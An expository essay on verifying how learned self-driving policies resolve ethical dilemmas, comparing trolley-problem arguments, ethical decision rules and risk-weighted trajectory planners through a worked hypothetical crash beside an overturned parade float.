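# Verifying How Learned Driving Policies Resolve Unforeseen Ethical Dilemmas

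## Learned driving policies and the dilemmas they may meet

A self-driving car turns readings from its cameras and other sensors into steering and braking. Engineers used to divide this work among separate programs for detecting the objects around the car, predicting their movements, and planning a path. Many current systems give most or all of it to a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that a computer tunes on examples. A learned driving policy is a trained network of this kind that maps sensor readings to a planned path or to steering and braking.

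Some cars that run on learned driving policies will face situations in which every available action harms or endangers someone, including situations that no designer anticipated. A regulator or the manufacturer's safety team may want to know in advance that the policy would choose correctly in these cases. This is hard to verify because the policy is a neural network whose rules nobody wrote down, and because people disagree about which choice is correct.

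### From steering networks to world models and language

The idea predates modern deep learning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to ALVINN, a network that mapped images of the road to steering commands, and treats PilotNet (2016) as the modern reference point. PilotNet's builders trained it on recordings of human driving, using behaviour cloning, and it then steered a car on real roads. In behaviour cloning, the computer repeatedly feeds the network a camera image, compares its steering command with what the human driver did at that moment, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference.

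In behavior cloning, the same view of a junction can require a left or a right turn, depending on where the car is going. Conditional imitation learning (2018) resolved this ambiguity by adding the navigation command as an input. Compounding errors were harder to fix. When the car drifts slightly from the line a human would have taken, its camera records views that are rare in the training data. The network does worse on these views, so the car drifts further, until it leaves its route or hits something.

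Most later systems output a trajectory, a short series of future positions, and leave the steering to a separate controller. A verifier can then check whether the trajectory would cause a collision or leave the road before the car follows it. UniAD (2023) trained detection, tracking, mapping and prediction together to improve the final plan. Other planners produce a probability distribution over many plans, because a network that has to match one recording tends to average the options. At a turn across traffic, for example, a driver may reasonably wait, creep forward or go, and the network would blend the three.

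World models also predict how the scene will develop. WoTE (2025) generates several candidate trajectories, predicts what follows from each and scores them. Guan and colleagues describe the training question as moving from what the expert did to "what consequences follow from candidate actions?" The predictions can be badly calibrated in rare cases such as dilemmas, even though the approach seems close to how a person might reason about one.

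The newest planners also use language. EMMA (2025) writes its driving plan as text. DRIFT (2026) adds a small language model that answers questions about the scene and comments on the car's actions. Large language models are slow and take a lot of compute to run in a car, so DRIFT also trains a lighter substitute for the language model's internal features, and the planner can run on either. When it alternated between the two, the system successfully completed 89.39% of its routes on Bench2Drive, a simulated test in which the car's actions change what it sees next. Verifiers have more to check because the plan may depend on which of the two the planner is using at that moment.

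### Why nobody can read the behaviour off the code

In a conventional emergency-braking program, a reviewer can find the line that applies the brakes when an obstacle is nearer than the stopping distance. The code of a learned policy describes layers of multiplication and addition and contains nothing about pedestrians, because the policy's behaviour is determined by its parameters. *DRIFT* has 255 million parameters, which is few by the standards of planners that use language, and there is no reason to expect any one of them to correspond to a rule.

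The training objective is not much more informative. Guan and colleagues point out that a recorded trajectory is one driver's response to one history of events, not a universal optimum. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few dilemmas, so a cloned policy's behaviour in a dilemma is a by-product of fitting other situations. Some developers instead use reinforcement learning, in which engineers define a numerical reward and the computer adjusts the policy over many trials to increase that reward. Even then, Roff (2018) writes in *The folly of trolleys*, there is no guarantee that the car will act predictably when it meets something completely new.

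A policy can also test well for the wrong reasons. Joint training allows shortcut learning, in which a network may rely heavily on the car's own speed and route and make little use of the camera images. Such a policy matches recorded driving well because cars mostly keep doing what they were already doing. Guan and colleagues also cite Fail2Drive, a benchmark of paired scenes in which strong models performed much worse when the testers altered the conditions. A verifier also cannot rely on the reasons a language model gives. The survey lists mismatch between explanation and action among the risks of language-based planners. For example, the commentary may mention people ahead while the plan depends on something else.

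### What a verifier has to establish

Since neither the code nor the training settles the matter, a verifier needs a specification, which is a precise statement of required behaviour. Verification is checking the system against that specification. Formal verification, the strictest kind, is a mathematical proof that the system meets the specification for every input in a stated set. Such proofs are harder to produce for larger networks.

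Makers limit their promises to an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they intend the vehicle to drive itself. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, calls the belief that a car able to drive itself in one such domain will manage in the others the "ODD fallacy". Even within its domain, a vehicle can meet an unforeseen situation, meaning one absent from the design assumptions, the training data and the test catalogue. This can happen on a dry street, in daylight, at a permitted speed.

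An ethical dilemma is a situation in which every available action breaks at least one of the ethical rules in force, so whether a situation is a dilemma depends on the rules. If the only rule is to stay in lane, a car with people blocking its lane faces no dilemma, because it can stay in lane and hit them without breaking the rule.

For anyone to call a choice in such a situation both verified and correct, three things must hold together:

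- **The standard is right.** The specification asks for what the car ought to do.
- **The situation is covered.** The specification gives an answer there, and the proof or the tests extend to it.
- **The network obeys the standard.** Its output in that situation is what the specification requires.

Each of the three can fail while the other two hold. A proof that a policy never crosses the centre line has no ethical value if crossing it was the right thing to do. A proof that a policy meets a good standard may not cover people lying flat on the road, if it assumes that pedestrians stand upright. And a well-chosen rule that clearly applies does not help if the network does not follow it.

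Hölzer, following the legal and technical work of Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair, argues that long testing of driving algorithms would first need a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour, which nobody has yet found. Regulators have so far set a more general standard. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vendor of vehicle software, says that a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its operational design domain, by preventing harm that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A dilemma that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and in which some harm is unavoidable, seems to meet neither condition.

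### The parade float

A hypothetical case can illustrate these questions. A car is travelling along a town street at 50 km/h. Two people lie in its lane beside an overturned parade float, which hides them from view until the car is 12 m away.

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 m every second. Suppose the brakes take effect 0.5 s after first detection and then slow the car at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The car travels 6.9 m during the delay and needs another 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 12.1 m to stop, or 19 m in all, but it has only 12 m. It starts braking 5.1 m from the two people and would hit them at √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 5.1) ≈ 10.6 m/s, or about 38 km/h.

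It has three options, with these risks of death:

| Option | Who is at risk | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | The two people on the road | 0.30 each |
| B. Swerve towards the other lane | An oncoming motorcyclist | 0.45 |
| C. Swerve into a wall | The passenger and a bystander on the pavement | 0.25 each |

The risks are assumed, not drawn from crash data. All other risks are zero, and nobody in the scene has acted recklessly. If the rules in force forbid exposing anyone to a serious risk of death, every option breaks them, so the case is an ethical dilemma. With these figures, which option is right also depends on the ethical theory applied.

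### Where the trolley problem comes from

Cases like this go back to a 1967 paper by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track where five men are working to another where there is one. Most people think the driver may turn. Foot compared him with a judge who could prevent a deadly riot by having an innocent man executed. Most people think the judge may not do so, even though in both cases one person would die instead of five. Foot argued that the cases differ because duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. The driver will kill somebody either way, so he may kill fewer, whereas the judge would kill one person to help others.

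The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made that explanation harder to defend with a case in which a bystander, who is not driving and would kill nobody by doing nothing, can throw a switch to divert the trolley. Diverting it seemed permissible here too, but pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley did not. Strictly, the trolley problem is the puzzle of why these judgements differ. Hölzer reports a survey in which about 90% of people accepted throwing the switch and about 10% accepted pushing the man, and notes that in 2008 Thomson gave up the view that the bystander may divert the trolley.

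When self-driving cars came into public discussion in the 2010s, psychologists and journalists rewrote the trolley problem with a car in place of the trolley. Philosophers and engineers have argued ever since about whether they should have done so.

### The case against such dilemmas

Roff bases her objection on a model of the self-driving car as a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. The car's sensors reveal only part of its true situation, called the state. The software keeps a probability for each possible state, takes an action, updates the probabilities from new sensor readings, and repeats. A policy maps those probabilities to actions. This loop never contains what makes up a trolley case, a single moment with two options and known results. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had argued in 2016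 that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about outcomes known for certain.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, adds that the assumptions behind trolley cases conflict, because a car slow enough to choose its path can usually stop, and at speeds where it can't stop it has too little control to choose. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, summarises Rebecca Davnall's argument that a car with working brakes will always do best to brake hard in its lane. Hölzer also wants braking to be the default.

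The parade float example is open to this objection. After the half-second delay, the car has 0.36 s before it reaches the two people. If it used all its grip to accelerate sideways at 8 m/s², it would move about half a metre, far too little to reach the other lane. If the delay were only 0.1 s, it could move 2.3 m. But with that shorter delay, braking in lane would reduce the impact speed from 38 to about 17 km/h, and the risks in option A would no longer be 0.30. Any change that gives the car more time to swerve also gives it more time to brake, so the example has to stipulate options B and C.

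Real crashes also give the critics some support. Nyholm recalls the Tesla driver who died in 2016 when the car's sensors failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. That was a failure of perception, so a theory of whom to save would not have helped. He also notes that trolley cases leave out much about responsibility. IATSS's *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, a Japanese document, considers responsibility in a case much like the parade float. The car can brake and hit a person ahead, swerve into a wall or pole, or mount the pavement. The guidelines give priority to the passenger and the bystander because the person ahead has suddenly dashed into the road. The people beside the float took no such risk, so the same reasoning cannot settle their case.

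### The case for them

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) gives the fullest defence of using trolley cases, and the defence does not depend on such crashes ever happening. Keeling observes that no real gas is an ideal gas, yet the ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Trolley cases likewise simplify a situation so that we can see which features make an action right or wrong.

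He demonstrates this with his own example, in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let the crowd die, or save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist, who will die. A standard that only told the car to minimise harm would require it to hit the motorcyclist. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the example shows that the standard is inadequate, however unlikely such a crash is.

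Uncertainty does not remove the need for such cases either. In the textbook model of choice under risk, the car should take the action $a$ that gives the largest value of

$$\sum_{i} cr(\omega_i)\, u(a(\omega_i))$$

Here each $\omega_i$ is a possible state of the world, such as the pedestrian stepping out or staying put, $cr$ is the probability that the software assigns to that state, and $u$ is the moral value of the action's outcome in that state. The critics are right that trolley cases leave out $cr$. Keeling replies that the cases were only ever about $u$, and that weighting values by probability is pointless until somebody has decided what the values are. Roff's own argument seems to lead to the same conclusion. She insists that engineers must specify what "right" means before a system can learn it, because otherwise "the math cannot help", so somebody has to work out what to specify.

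Several philosophers have proposed algorithms that take a trolley-style crash as input and return the permitted actions. Keeling concedes that there is a decisive objection to these proposals, since cars lack the necessary knowledge and neural networks do not follow explicit rules of this sort. His argument still supports using dilemmas to judge a standard, as opposed to a car. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* similarly calls the use of dilemmas to validate decision-making algorithms a misapplication of thought experiments, but allows that they have other proper uses in machine ethics. Even a hundred approved answers to trolley cases show very little about how a policy will drive.

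The other reply accepts the critics' picture of driving but argues that ordinary driving involves moral choices too. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts hard braking, following distance and the way a car passes cyclists as moral choices about who bears how much risk. For example, if passing a little closer to cyclists moves a one-in-ten-million risk of death from passengers to cyclists, a fleet that does this a hundred million times shifts about ten deaths from passengers to cyclists, even if no trip involves a dilemma.

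*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) tests in simulation how a planner's setting divides collision risk between the car and other road users. The planner estimates each risk twice, from the car's side and from the other road user's, because a crash may hurt a cyclist far more than a passenger, and a driver may not have seen the car in a blind spot. The setting makes the planner minimise the car's own risk, the others' risk or the average of the two. Across 683 scenarios of junctions, merging and motorway driving, minimising the average instead of the car's own risk raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. At one T-junction, the car turned ahead of the traffic when minimising its own risk and waited when minimising the average. The percentages may not carry over to real streets,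 because the simulated traffic did not react to the car and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about it, but it is much less doubtful that the setting changes who bears the risk.

The public also seems to care about this. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), almost 11,000 people in eight countries judged how a car should divide risk in traffic. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident.

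I would not call this a win for either side, since Himmelreich too wants attention on mundane driving.

 

Both sides can agree that the parade float case adds a question of speed. At about 37 km/h, the same car with the same half-second delay would have stopped just short of the two people. The policy that has to handle the last 12 metres also set the speed at which the car approached a wreck it could not see past. Tolksdorf and colleagues could tell from a setting how risk was divided. A learned policy also divides risk, but it has no such setting, and nobody wrote down the proportions. A specification for this street therefore has to cover speed where the view is blocked, as well as the choice between braking and swerving.

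## What counts as a correct choice under different ethical theories

A specification for the last 12 metres before the parade float must select one of three actions: brake in lane (A), swerve towards the motorcyclist (B) or swerve into the wall (C). Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing among them, and engineers have turned several of these rules into formulas. We write $p_i(a)$ for the risk of death that action $a$ imposes on person $i$. The five people are the two on the road, the motorcyclist, the passenger and the bystander. With the risks assumed earlier, three well-known rules each select a different action.

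| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | B |
| Minimise the highest individual risk | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | C |
| Never redirect danger onto people who are not already in it | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | A |

A policy that swerved towards the motorcyclist would pass a test based on expected deaths but fail one based on either of the other rules.

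### Minimising expected deaths

Consequentialism is the view that the right action is the one with the best expected outcome. If deaths are the only outcome that counts, the rule is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_i p_i(a)$$

The sum is the expected number of deaths. If the same situation arose 100 times, about 60 people would die under A, 45 under B and 50 under C. Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, counts everything that affects people's welfare, so a fuller calculation would replace the risk of death with a measure of expected harm that also counts injuries such as a lifelong disability.

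Engineers can easily use this rule because planning software already minimises cost functions. It also gives an answer whenever the car can estimate the risks, even in situations nobody foresaw. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) count this generality in its favour, but they doubt that it is permissible to make one person worse off so that others gain more.

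The motorcyclist could press that doubt, because he was in no danger until the car turned towards him, and under B he bears a higher risk than anybody bears under A or C. The rule treats his risk of 0.45 as less bad than two risks of 0.30, which add up to 0.60, although no single person faces a risk that high. The rule would also steer cars towards riders who protect themselves, since better protective clothing would lower his risk and make B look better still.

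A consequentialist can answer the point about clothing by judging the policy over many years instead of one crash at a time. If riders knew that cars aimed at well-protected people, they would have a reason to wear less protection, and the resulting deaths count in the total. The consequentialist can answer the motorcyclist's own complaint by pointing out that nobody knows, before setting out, which of the five people they will be. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them faces a risk of 0.12 under A, 0.09 under B and 0.10 under C, and so has reason to want cars that choose B. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, a German ethics commission took a similar position in 2017, rejecting the sacrifice of innocent people for others but accepting minimising the number of victims while their identities are still undetermined. The reply to the motorcyclist is less convincing for people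 who ride every day, because they already know which of the five they are likely to be.

### Minimising the highest individual risk

Contractualism is the view that the right rule is one that nobody affected could reasonably reject. On this view nobody may add up the complaints of several people, so the comparison runs person by person. Under A, the strongest complaint comes from either of the two people on the road, who face 0.30. Under B it comes from the motorcyclist at 0.45, and under C from the passenger or the bystander at 0.25. The least objectionable option is the one whose strongest complaint is weakest:

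$$a^* = \arg\min_a \max_i p_i(a)$$

Another argument for this formula starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. In 2017, Derek Leben applied this idea to crashes. In Geisslinger and colleagues' summary, Leben's car estimates everybody's chance of survival under each action and takes the action that self-interested people would agree to if they didn't know who they would be in the crash. Leben argues that such people would maximise the lowest chance of survival, a strategy called maximin. This is the same as minimising the highest risk of death.

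But the consequentialist's answer to the motorcyclist also relied on people not knowing who they would be, and it led to B. The economist John Harsanyi argued against Rawls that someone with an equal chance of being in every position should go by the average. A self-interested person behind the veil has a 0.91 chance of surviving under B and 0.90 under C. Leben therefore needs a reason for that person to accept the lower chance, and self-interest does not seem to provide one. A contractualist has a better reason: the choice must be justifiable to each person as things turn out, and the motorcyclist's risk is no lower because he might have been somebody else.

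The usual objection is that the rule ignores how many people are at risk. Suppose one action exposes a single person to a 0.26 risk of death and another exposes a thousand people to a risk of 0.25 each. The rule selects the second action, with 250 expected deaths, because its highest individual risk is 0.01 lower. Geisslinger and colleagues give a more extreme example, building on Keeling's criticism of Leben. In one option, a person has a 1% chance of suffering the greatest possible harm, which they set at 1, and everybody else is safe. In the other, that person and a whole crowd are certain to suffer a harm of 0.99. Their version of maximin compares only the size of the worst harm, not its probability, so it selects the second option. The formula above avoids this result because it compares risks, 0.01 against 0.99, but it still selects the action that endangers a thousand people in the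 first example.

A contractualist can reply that when the strongest complaints are nearly equal, the choice should depend on how many people are affected. That would save the thousand, but the rule then needs a tolerance that defines "nearly equal". In the parade float case, the highest risks under B and C differ by 0.20. A tolerance of that size would make B eligible again, and the rule would give the same answer as counting deaths.

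### Duties not to harm

Deontology is the view that duties or rights require some actions and forbid others, even at the cost of a worse outcome. To write the prohibition on redirecting danger as a formula, let $a_0$ be braking in lane and let $E$ be the people whom $a_0$ endangers. The permitted actions are

$$\{\,a : p_i(a) \le p_i(a_0)\ \text{for every person } i \text{ outside } E\,\}$$

and the car takes whichever of them is best for the people in $E$. Option B raises the motorcyclist's risk from 0 to 0.45, and C raises the risks of the passenger and the bystander from 0 to 0.25, so only A remains. As written, the formula forbids even a one-in-a-billion increase, which would rule out almost every evasive manoeuvre. A usable version needs a threshold for serious risk.

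One argument for the prohibition is that killing is worse than letting die. Someone who leaves a railway switch alone lets the five on the track die, while someone who throws it kills the one. It is doubtful that this distinction applies to a car. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that trajectory planning has no preset position like a switch's, because the software computes every candidate path, including the straight one, and follows one of them. On this view, the car hits the two people in its lane just as actively as it would hit the motorcyclist. Foot thought the same of her tram driver, and her reasoning supports B.

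Schmidt (2022), in *Kant on Trolleys and Autonomous Driving*, disagrees with Foot about the driver. She imagines a careful motorist who fatally hits a boy when he suddenly cycles across the road. She denies that the motorist killed him in a morally relevant sense, because the motorist neither intended his death nor was negligent. In her view the trolley driver is in the same position, since his only alternative is a killing that he may not commit. Schmidt finds the programmer of a self-driving car closer to Thomson's bystander than to the driver, since neither the programmer nor the bystander set the vehicle in motion. This would matter a great deal under Foot's principles, which allow the driver to divert the trolley but not the bystander. Schmidt concludes that Kant's ethics allows neither of them to divert it.

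Her comparison supports option A only if the car was driving carefully. If 50 km/h was too fast for a street where a wreck blocked the view, the collision looks more like negligence than like the accident with the boy.

Another argument comes from Kant's principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means. It explains quite well why pushing the large man off the footbridge seems wrong, since his body stops the trolley. It does not rule out B or C, because swerving would protect the two people on the road just as well if the other lane were empty, and the wall would stop the car just as well with nobody beside it. Kleingeld uses the same idea in *Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem* to distinguish the bystander at the switch from the person on the footbridge.

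Kahn (2024), in *Kantian Trolleyology*, explains that Kleingeld's test depends on the agent's reasoning. You use someone merely as a means if your plan relies on them and you would go ahead without their actual consent. Both Kahn and Schmidt doubt that this works for a looped track, where the trolley would return to the five people unless one man's body stopped it. Kleingeld holds that a person who diverts the trolley there need not be using the man. The test is also hard to apply to a learned driving policy, because nobody can read a plan off the network's parameters. A tester could instead remove the person from a simulated scene and see whether the same manoeuvre still protects everybody else.

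Deontologists can also reach B. The doctrine of double effect, from Catholic moral theology, permits an otherwise acceptable act with a foreseen bad effect if the agent neither intends the harm nor uses it as a means, and the good is proportionate to the harm. Swerving into the other lane seems to meet these conditions if 0.60 against 0.45 is proportionate enough. Schmidt argues that Kant could not accept the doctrine because applying it requires weighing the worth of some people against that of others.

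The number of people at risk is also a problem for the prohibition. If twenty people lay beside the float, each facing a risk of 0.30, A would kill six of them on average, yet the car still could not expose the motorcyclist to a risk of 0.45. Some deontologists allow the duty to be overridden when enough people are at risk, but they then have to specify how many. Geisslinger and colleagues also object on practical grounds that strict rules ignore probabilities, so a car may do something dangerous in order to comply, and that engineers have to write a rule in advance for every unusual case. The second objection is weaker against a general prohibition, which covers unusual cases such as the parade float without a specific rule for each.

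### Why Kantian ethics is not a rule to stay in lane

Schmidt concludes that the trolley should keep to its track. Her argument rests on Kant's distinction between narrow duties, which leave no latitude, and wide duties, which require people to adopt an aim such as helping others but leave them some freedom about when and how. The duty not to kill an innocent person is narrow and the duty to rescue is wide, so on her reading the two never truly conflict, and killing one person to rescue five is wrong. This does not support programming Kant's ethics as "stay in lane", because the argument gives no reason against moving into an empty lane. Staying in lane also differs from not intervening, since a car has to steer to stay in its lane on a bend.

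Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, describes a case in which staying in lane is wrong. Five people are stranded ahead of a driver who could safely change lanes. A driver who stays in lane and kills them has broken a prior legal duty to drive safely, and calling this only an omission is no defence.

Wright instead uses Kant's distinction between duties of right and duties of virtue. Others may enforce duties of right, because public law can specify the outward behaviour they require, but cannot rightfully enforce duties of virtue, because people disagree about what these require in a particular case. Wright proposes that machines should put duties of right before anybody's ethical preferences, and calls machines that do so rightful. In the footbridge case, the large man's settled right not to be pushed to his death therefore takes priority over the duty to rescue, which is only a duty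 of virtue.

The tram driver's duty not to kill the one conflicts with the duty not to kill the five. Both are duties of right, so the priority of right over virtue cannot settle the conflict. Wright thinks it rational for a driver to violate as few rights as possible, but denies that anyone may rightfully enforce either duty while the two contradict each other. A legitimate public authority has to remove the contradiction, and different jurisdictions may do so differently. The parade float case seems to be a conflict of this kind, because the people on the road and the people beside it all have a right that the car not kill them. If so, none of the three actions is correct until the law makes one correct.

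*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, an earlier version of the argument, describes a car that can avoid five people illegally crossing a motorway only by killing a motorcyclist. If manufacturers must pay for every death regardless of fault, they will program the car to swerve, because one death costs them less than five. If victims' own fault bars compensation, manufacturers will program it to drive on. The paper accepts both results as legitimate in their own jurisdictions. Critics could fairly object that this makes who dies depend on the cost of compensation. Wright's 2022 chapter says that rationality limits which solutions a public authority may adopt, but it does not specify which ones are excluded.

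Duties of right suit verification because they concern only outward conduct. Someone who keeps a contract only because they fear a lawsuit has still kept it. Likewise, a tester can check whether a car complied without asking whether the network has motives.

Kantians also disagree about the basic trolley case. Of the six philosophers whose readings Kahn examines, Paul Guyer holds that diverting the trolley is obligatory, since treating humanity as an end may require preserving as many people as possible. Kleingeld and Samuel Kerstein hold that diverting it does not use the one person as a means, though it may be wrong for some other reason. Schmidt and James Mahon hold that diverting it is wrong. Allen Wood rejects most arguments from such cases.

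Kahn finds fault with all six. Guyer's reasoning, Kahn objects, would also justify pushing the large man. Schmidt admits that diverting the trolley uses nobody merely as a means and then appeals to the duty not to kill, but Kahn thinks she needed to derive that duty. Schmidt also argues that Kant's principle requires respect for each person's dignity, and Kahn answers that she again assumes the duty in order to show that diverting the trolley is disrespectful. A manufacturer that claims its car follows Kantian ethics therefore tells us very little until it states the exact duty the car follows.

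### The ethics of risk

People who agree on a theory may still choose different formulas for it. In *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020) tested three rules on a simulated car that could not avoid a collision, with two pedestrians in the road and an oncoming vehicle. The utilitarian rule minimised total expected harm. The contractarian rule, based on Rawls, started with the action whose harms were most equal, then reduced the largest harm as long as nobody else's rose. This differs slightly from the contractualist formula above, though both give C for the parade float. The egalitarian rule multiplied harms by a measure of how unequal they were.

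The car hit a pedestrian every time. Under the utilitarian rule it braked, and the final impact was at 3.1 m/s. Under the contractarian rule it held its speed and hit at 4 m/s. Under the egalitarian rule it predicted that it would strike both pedestrians, sped up, and hit at 4.5 m/s. The speeds were so low that the available fatality curves showed no difference between road users, so the researchers gave everybody the same vulnerability. The calculation therefore treated a pedestrian as no more fragile than a car. The experiment shows that the rules can produce different behavior in software, but it is poor evidence about which of them protects pedestrians.

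Geisslinger and colleagues proposed combining such principles. They work in the ethics of risk, the study of which risks people may impose on one another. The researchers define the risk to a road user as

$$R = p \cdot H$$

where $p$ is the probability of a collision and $H$ is the estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. They considered minimising total risk, which ignores how the risk is distributed, and maximin, with the problem described above. They also considered making risks as equal as possible. That principle prefers two certain deaths to a 1% chance that one of the two people suffers a trivial injury. Their conclusion was that no single principle is enough.

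Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the idea into a working planner. At each time step it goes through the following steps:

1. It generates many candidate trajectories. For each one it estimates the probability of hitting every other road user, using a neural network that predicts where they will go.
2. It estimates the harm of each possible collision from the masses, speeds, angle and point of impact. The researchers fitted this estimate to US crash records. It stands for the chance of a serious injury, so the planner does not count deaths separately.
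3. It sorts the trajectories into four levels: valid ones, ones that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, ones that lead to a collision, and physically impossible ones.
4. It takes the cheapest trajectory from the best level available. For valid trajectories the cost includes comfort and progress. If there are none, only risk counts.

The risk part of the cost is

$$J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

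$J_B$ is the average risk over all road users and $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. $J_M$ is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 to reduce its influence. $J_R$ is a discount on the risk to people responsible for the danger, such as a cyclist who breaks a traffic rule. Motor vehicles always get a small discount because they bring more danger into traffic. The weights $w$ set how much each principle counts.

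The researchers compared this planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They gave the principles equal weights and left out responsibility because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was significantly lower under the ethical one. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car. The results for simulated accidents were broadly similar, except that total harm to other road users was about the same under both planners, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of accidents.

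These results suggest that a car can take other people's risk into account without making its passengers much worse off. They do not show that the resulting distribution of risk is fair, since any planner that gives some weight to pedestrians should protect them better than one that gives none. The risk estimates are also one-sided, because the car can add up its own risk from every possible collision but can estimate other people's risk only from collisions with itself. Tolksdorf and colleagues make the related criticism that existing planners do not assess risk from the other road user's perspective.

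In 2021, Geisslinger and colleagues suggested raising the collision probability near areas the car cannot see into, which could make it slow down. But the 2022 planner modelled only uncertainty about the movements of other road users. This matters for the parade float, because nothing in the version they tested would make the car slow down for people hidden behind a wreck.

### What the weights decide

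To apply the cost function to the parade float, we can simplify by assuming that a collision is certain under each option, using the risk of death as the harm, leaving out responsibility and setting the power in $J_M$ to 1. All three options then fall below the valid level, so only risk counts.

| Term | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk, $J_B$ | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Average difference, $J_E$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
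| Greatest harm, $J_M$ | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Total with weights of 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Equal weights give C. The car chooses B only if

$$0.01\,w_B > 0.03\,w_E + 0.20\,w_M$$

If $w_E$ and $w_M$ are equal, $w_B$ has to be more than 23 times as large as either. The consequentialist and the contractualist therefore disagree about whether this ratio should be above or below 23.

No choice of positive weights makes the planner choose A, because C has a lower cost on every line of the table. Someone who believes the car must not redirect danger onto the bystander cannot express this by adjusting the weights. They would need a filter that removes trajectories that do so before the planner compares costs, much as the maximum acceptable risk does.

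Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights to a social consensus and accept that it may differ between countries or even individuals. In some cases the exact weights hardly matter. When the researchers applied the method to the ordinary trolley problem in their 2021 paper, the two options tied on equality and maximin, so any positive weight on total risk was enough to save the five. When they changed the case so that the five would each suffer a harm of only 0.2, the options tied on total risk and the other two principles favoured hitting the five. The weights become decisive when the principles favour different options, as they do beside the float.

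This planner is conventional software, so an inspector can at least look up the weights. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same three principles in cost functions for reinforcement learning and compares an "ethical" mode with a "selfish" one that considers only the car's own risk. After training, an inspector can no longer find the weights in the policy.

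Under ethical valence theory, which Katherine Evans, de Moura and others proposed in 2020, each road user has a claim on the car to safety. The strength of that claim, or its valence, can depend on things such as how vulnerable the person is and what society expects. The car should respond to the claims according to a chosen moral profile, which sets, for example, how far it may put its own passenger at risk to protect somebody with a stronger claim. The theory can capture the common view that a car owes something special both to its passengers and to pedestrians. However, it can't settle the parade float case until somebody ranks the passenger, the motorcyclist and the people on foot and chooses a profile, and the ranking raises much the same dispute as the weights.

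### When the car misjudges the risk

All these calculations assumed that each person on the road has a 0.30 risk of death if the car brakes in lane. Suppose the risk is 0.22 instead. Option A, braking in lane, then has 0.44 expected deaths, against 0.45 for B and 0.50 for C. Its highest individual risk is 0.22, against 0.45 for B and 0.25 for C. Braking in lane is then correct under all three rules in the opening table. It has the lowest cost on every term of the planner's formula, so its total cost is the lowest whatever the weights.

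Minimising expected deaths favours A, braking in lane, once the figure drops below 0.225, while minimising the highest risk favours it below 0.25. At 0.24, the consequentialist would therefore swerve towards the motorcyclist and the contractualist would brake in lane.

A small error can move the risk of death from 0.30 to 0.22. Assume that each extra km/h of impact speed multiplies the odds of death by 1.1. An impact at 34 km/h instead of 38 km/h would then lower the risk by about that much. With the same braking, the car would hit the two people at 34 km/h if they were 13.5 m away when it detected them, not 12 m. A 1.5 m error in judging the distance is therefore enough to change the answer, as is an error of about a tenth of a second in predicting when the brakes will take effect.

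For a consequentialist, a car that follows this rule should guard much more against underestimating the danger ahead than against overestimating it, at least with these figures. If the true risk is 0.30 and the car estimates 0.22, it brakes in lane and causes 0.15 more expected deaths than B would have. If the true risk is 0.22 and the car estimates 0.30, it swerves and causes only 0.01 more than A would have.

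Under the prohibition on redirecting danger, A is the correct choice at either figure. Applying the rule depends instead on whether the car has correctly identified who is already in danger. If the overturned float were sliding into the other lane, the motorcyclist might already be at risk, and swerving towards him would no longer count as endangering somebody who was safe. The rule also fails if the car mistakes the two people lying on the road for debris.

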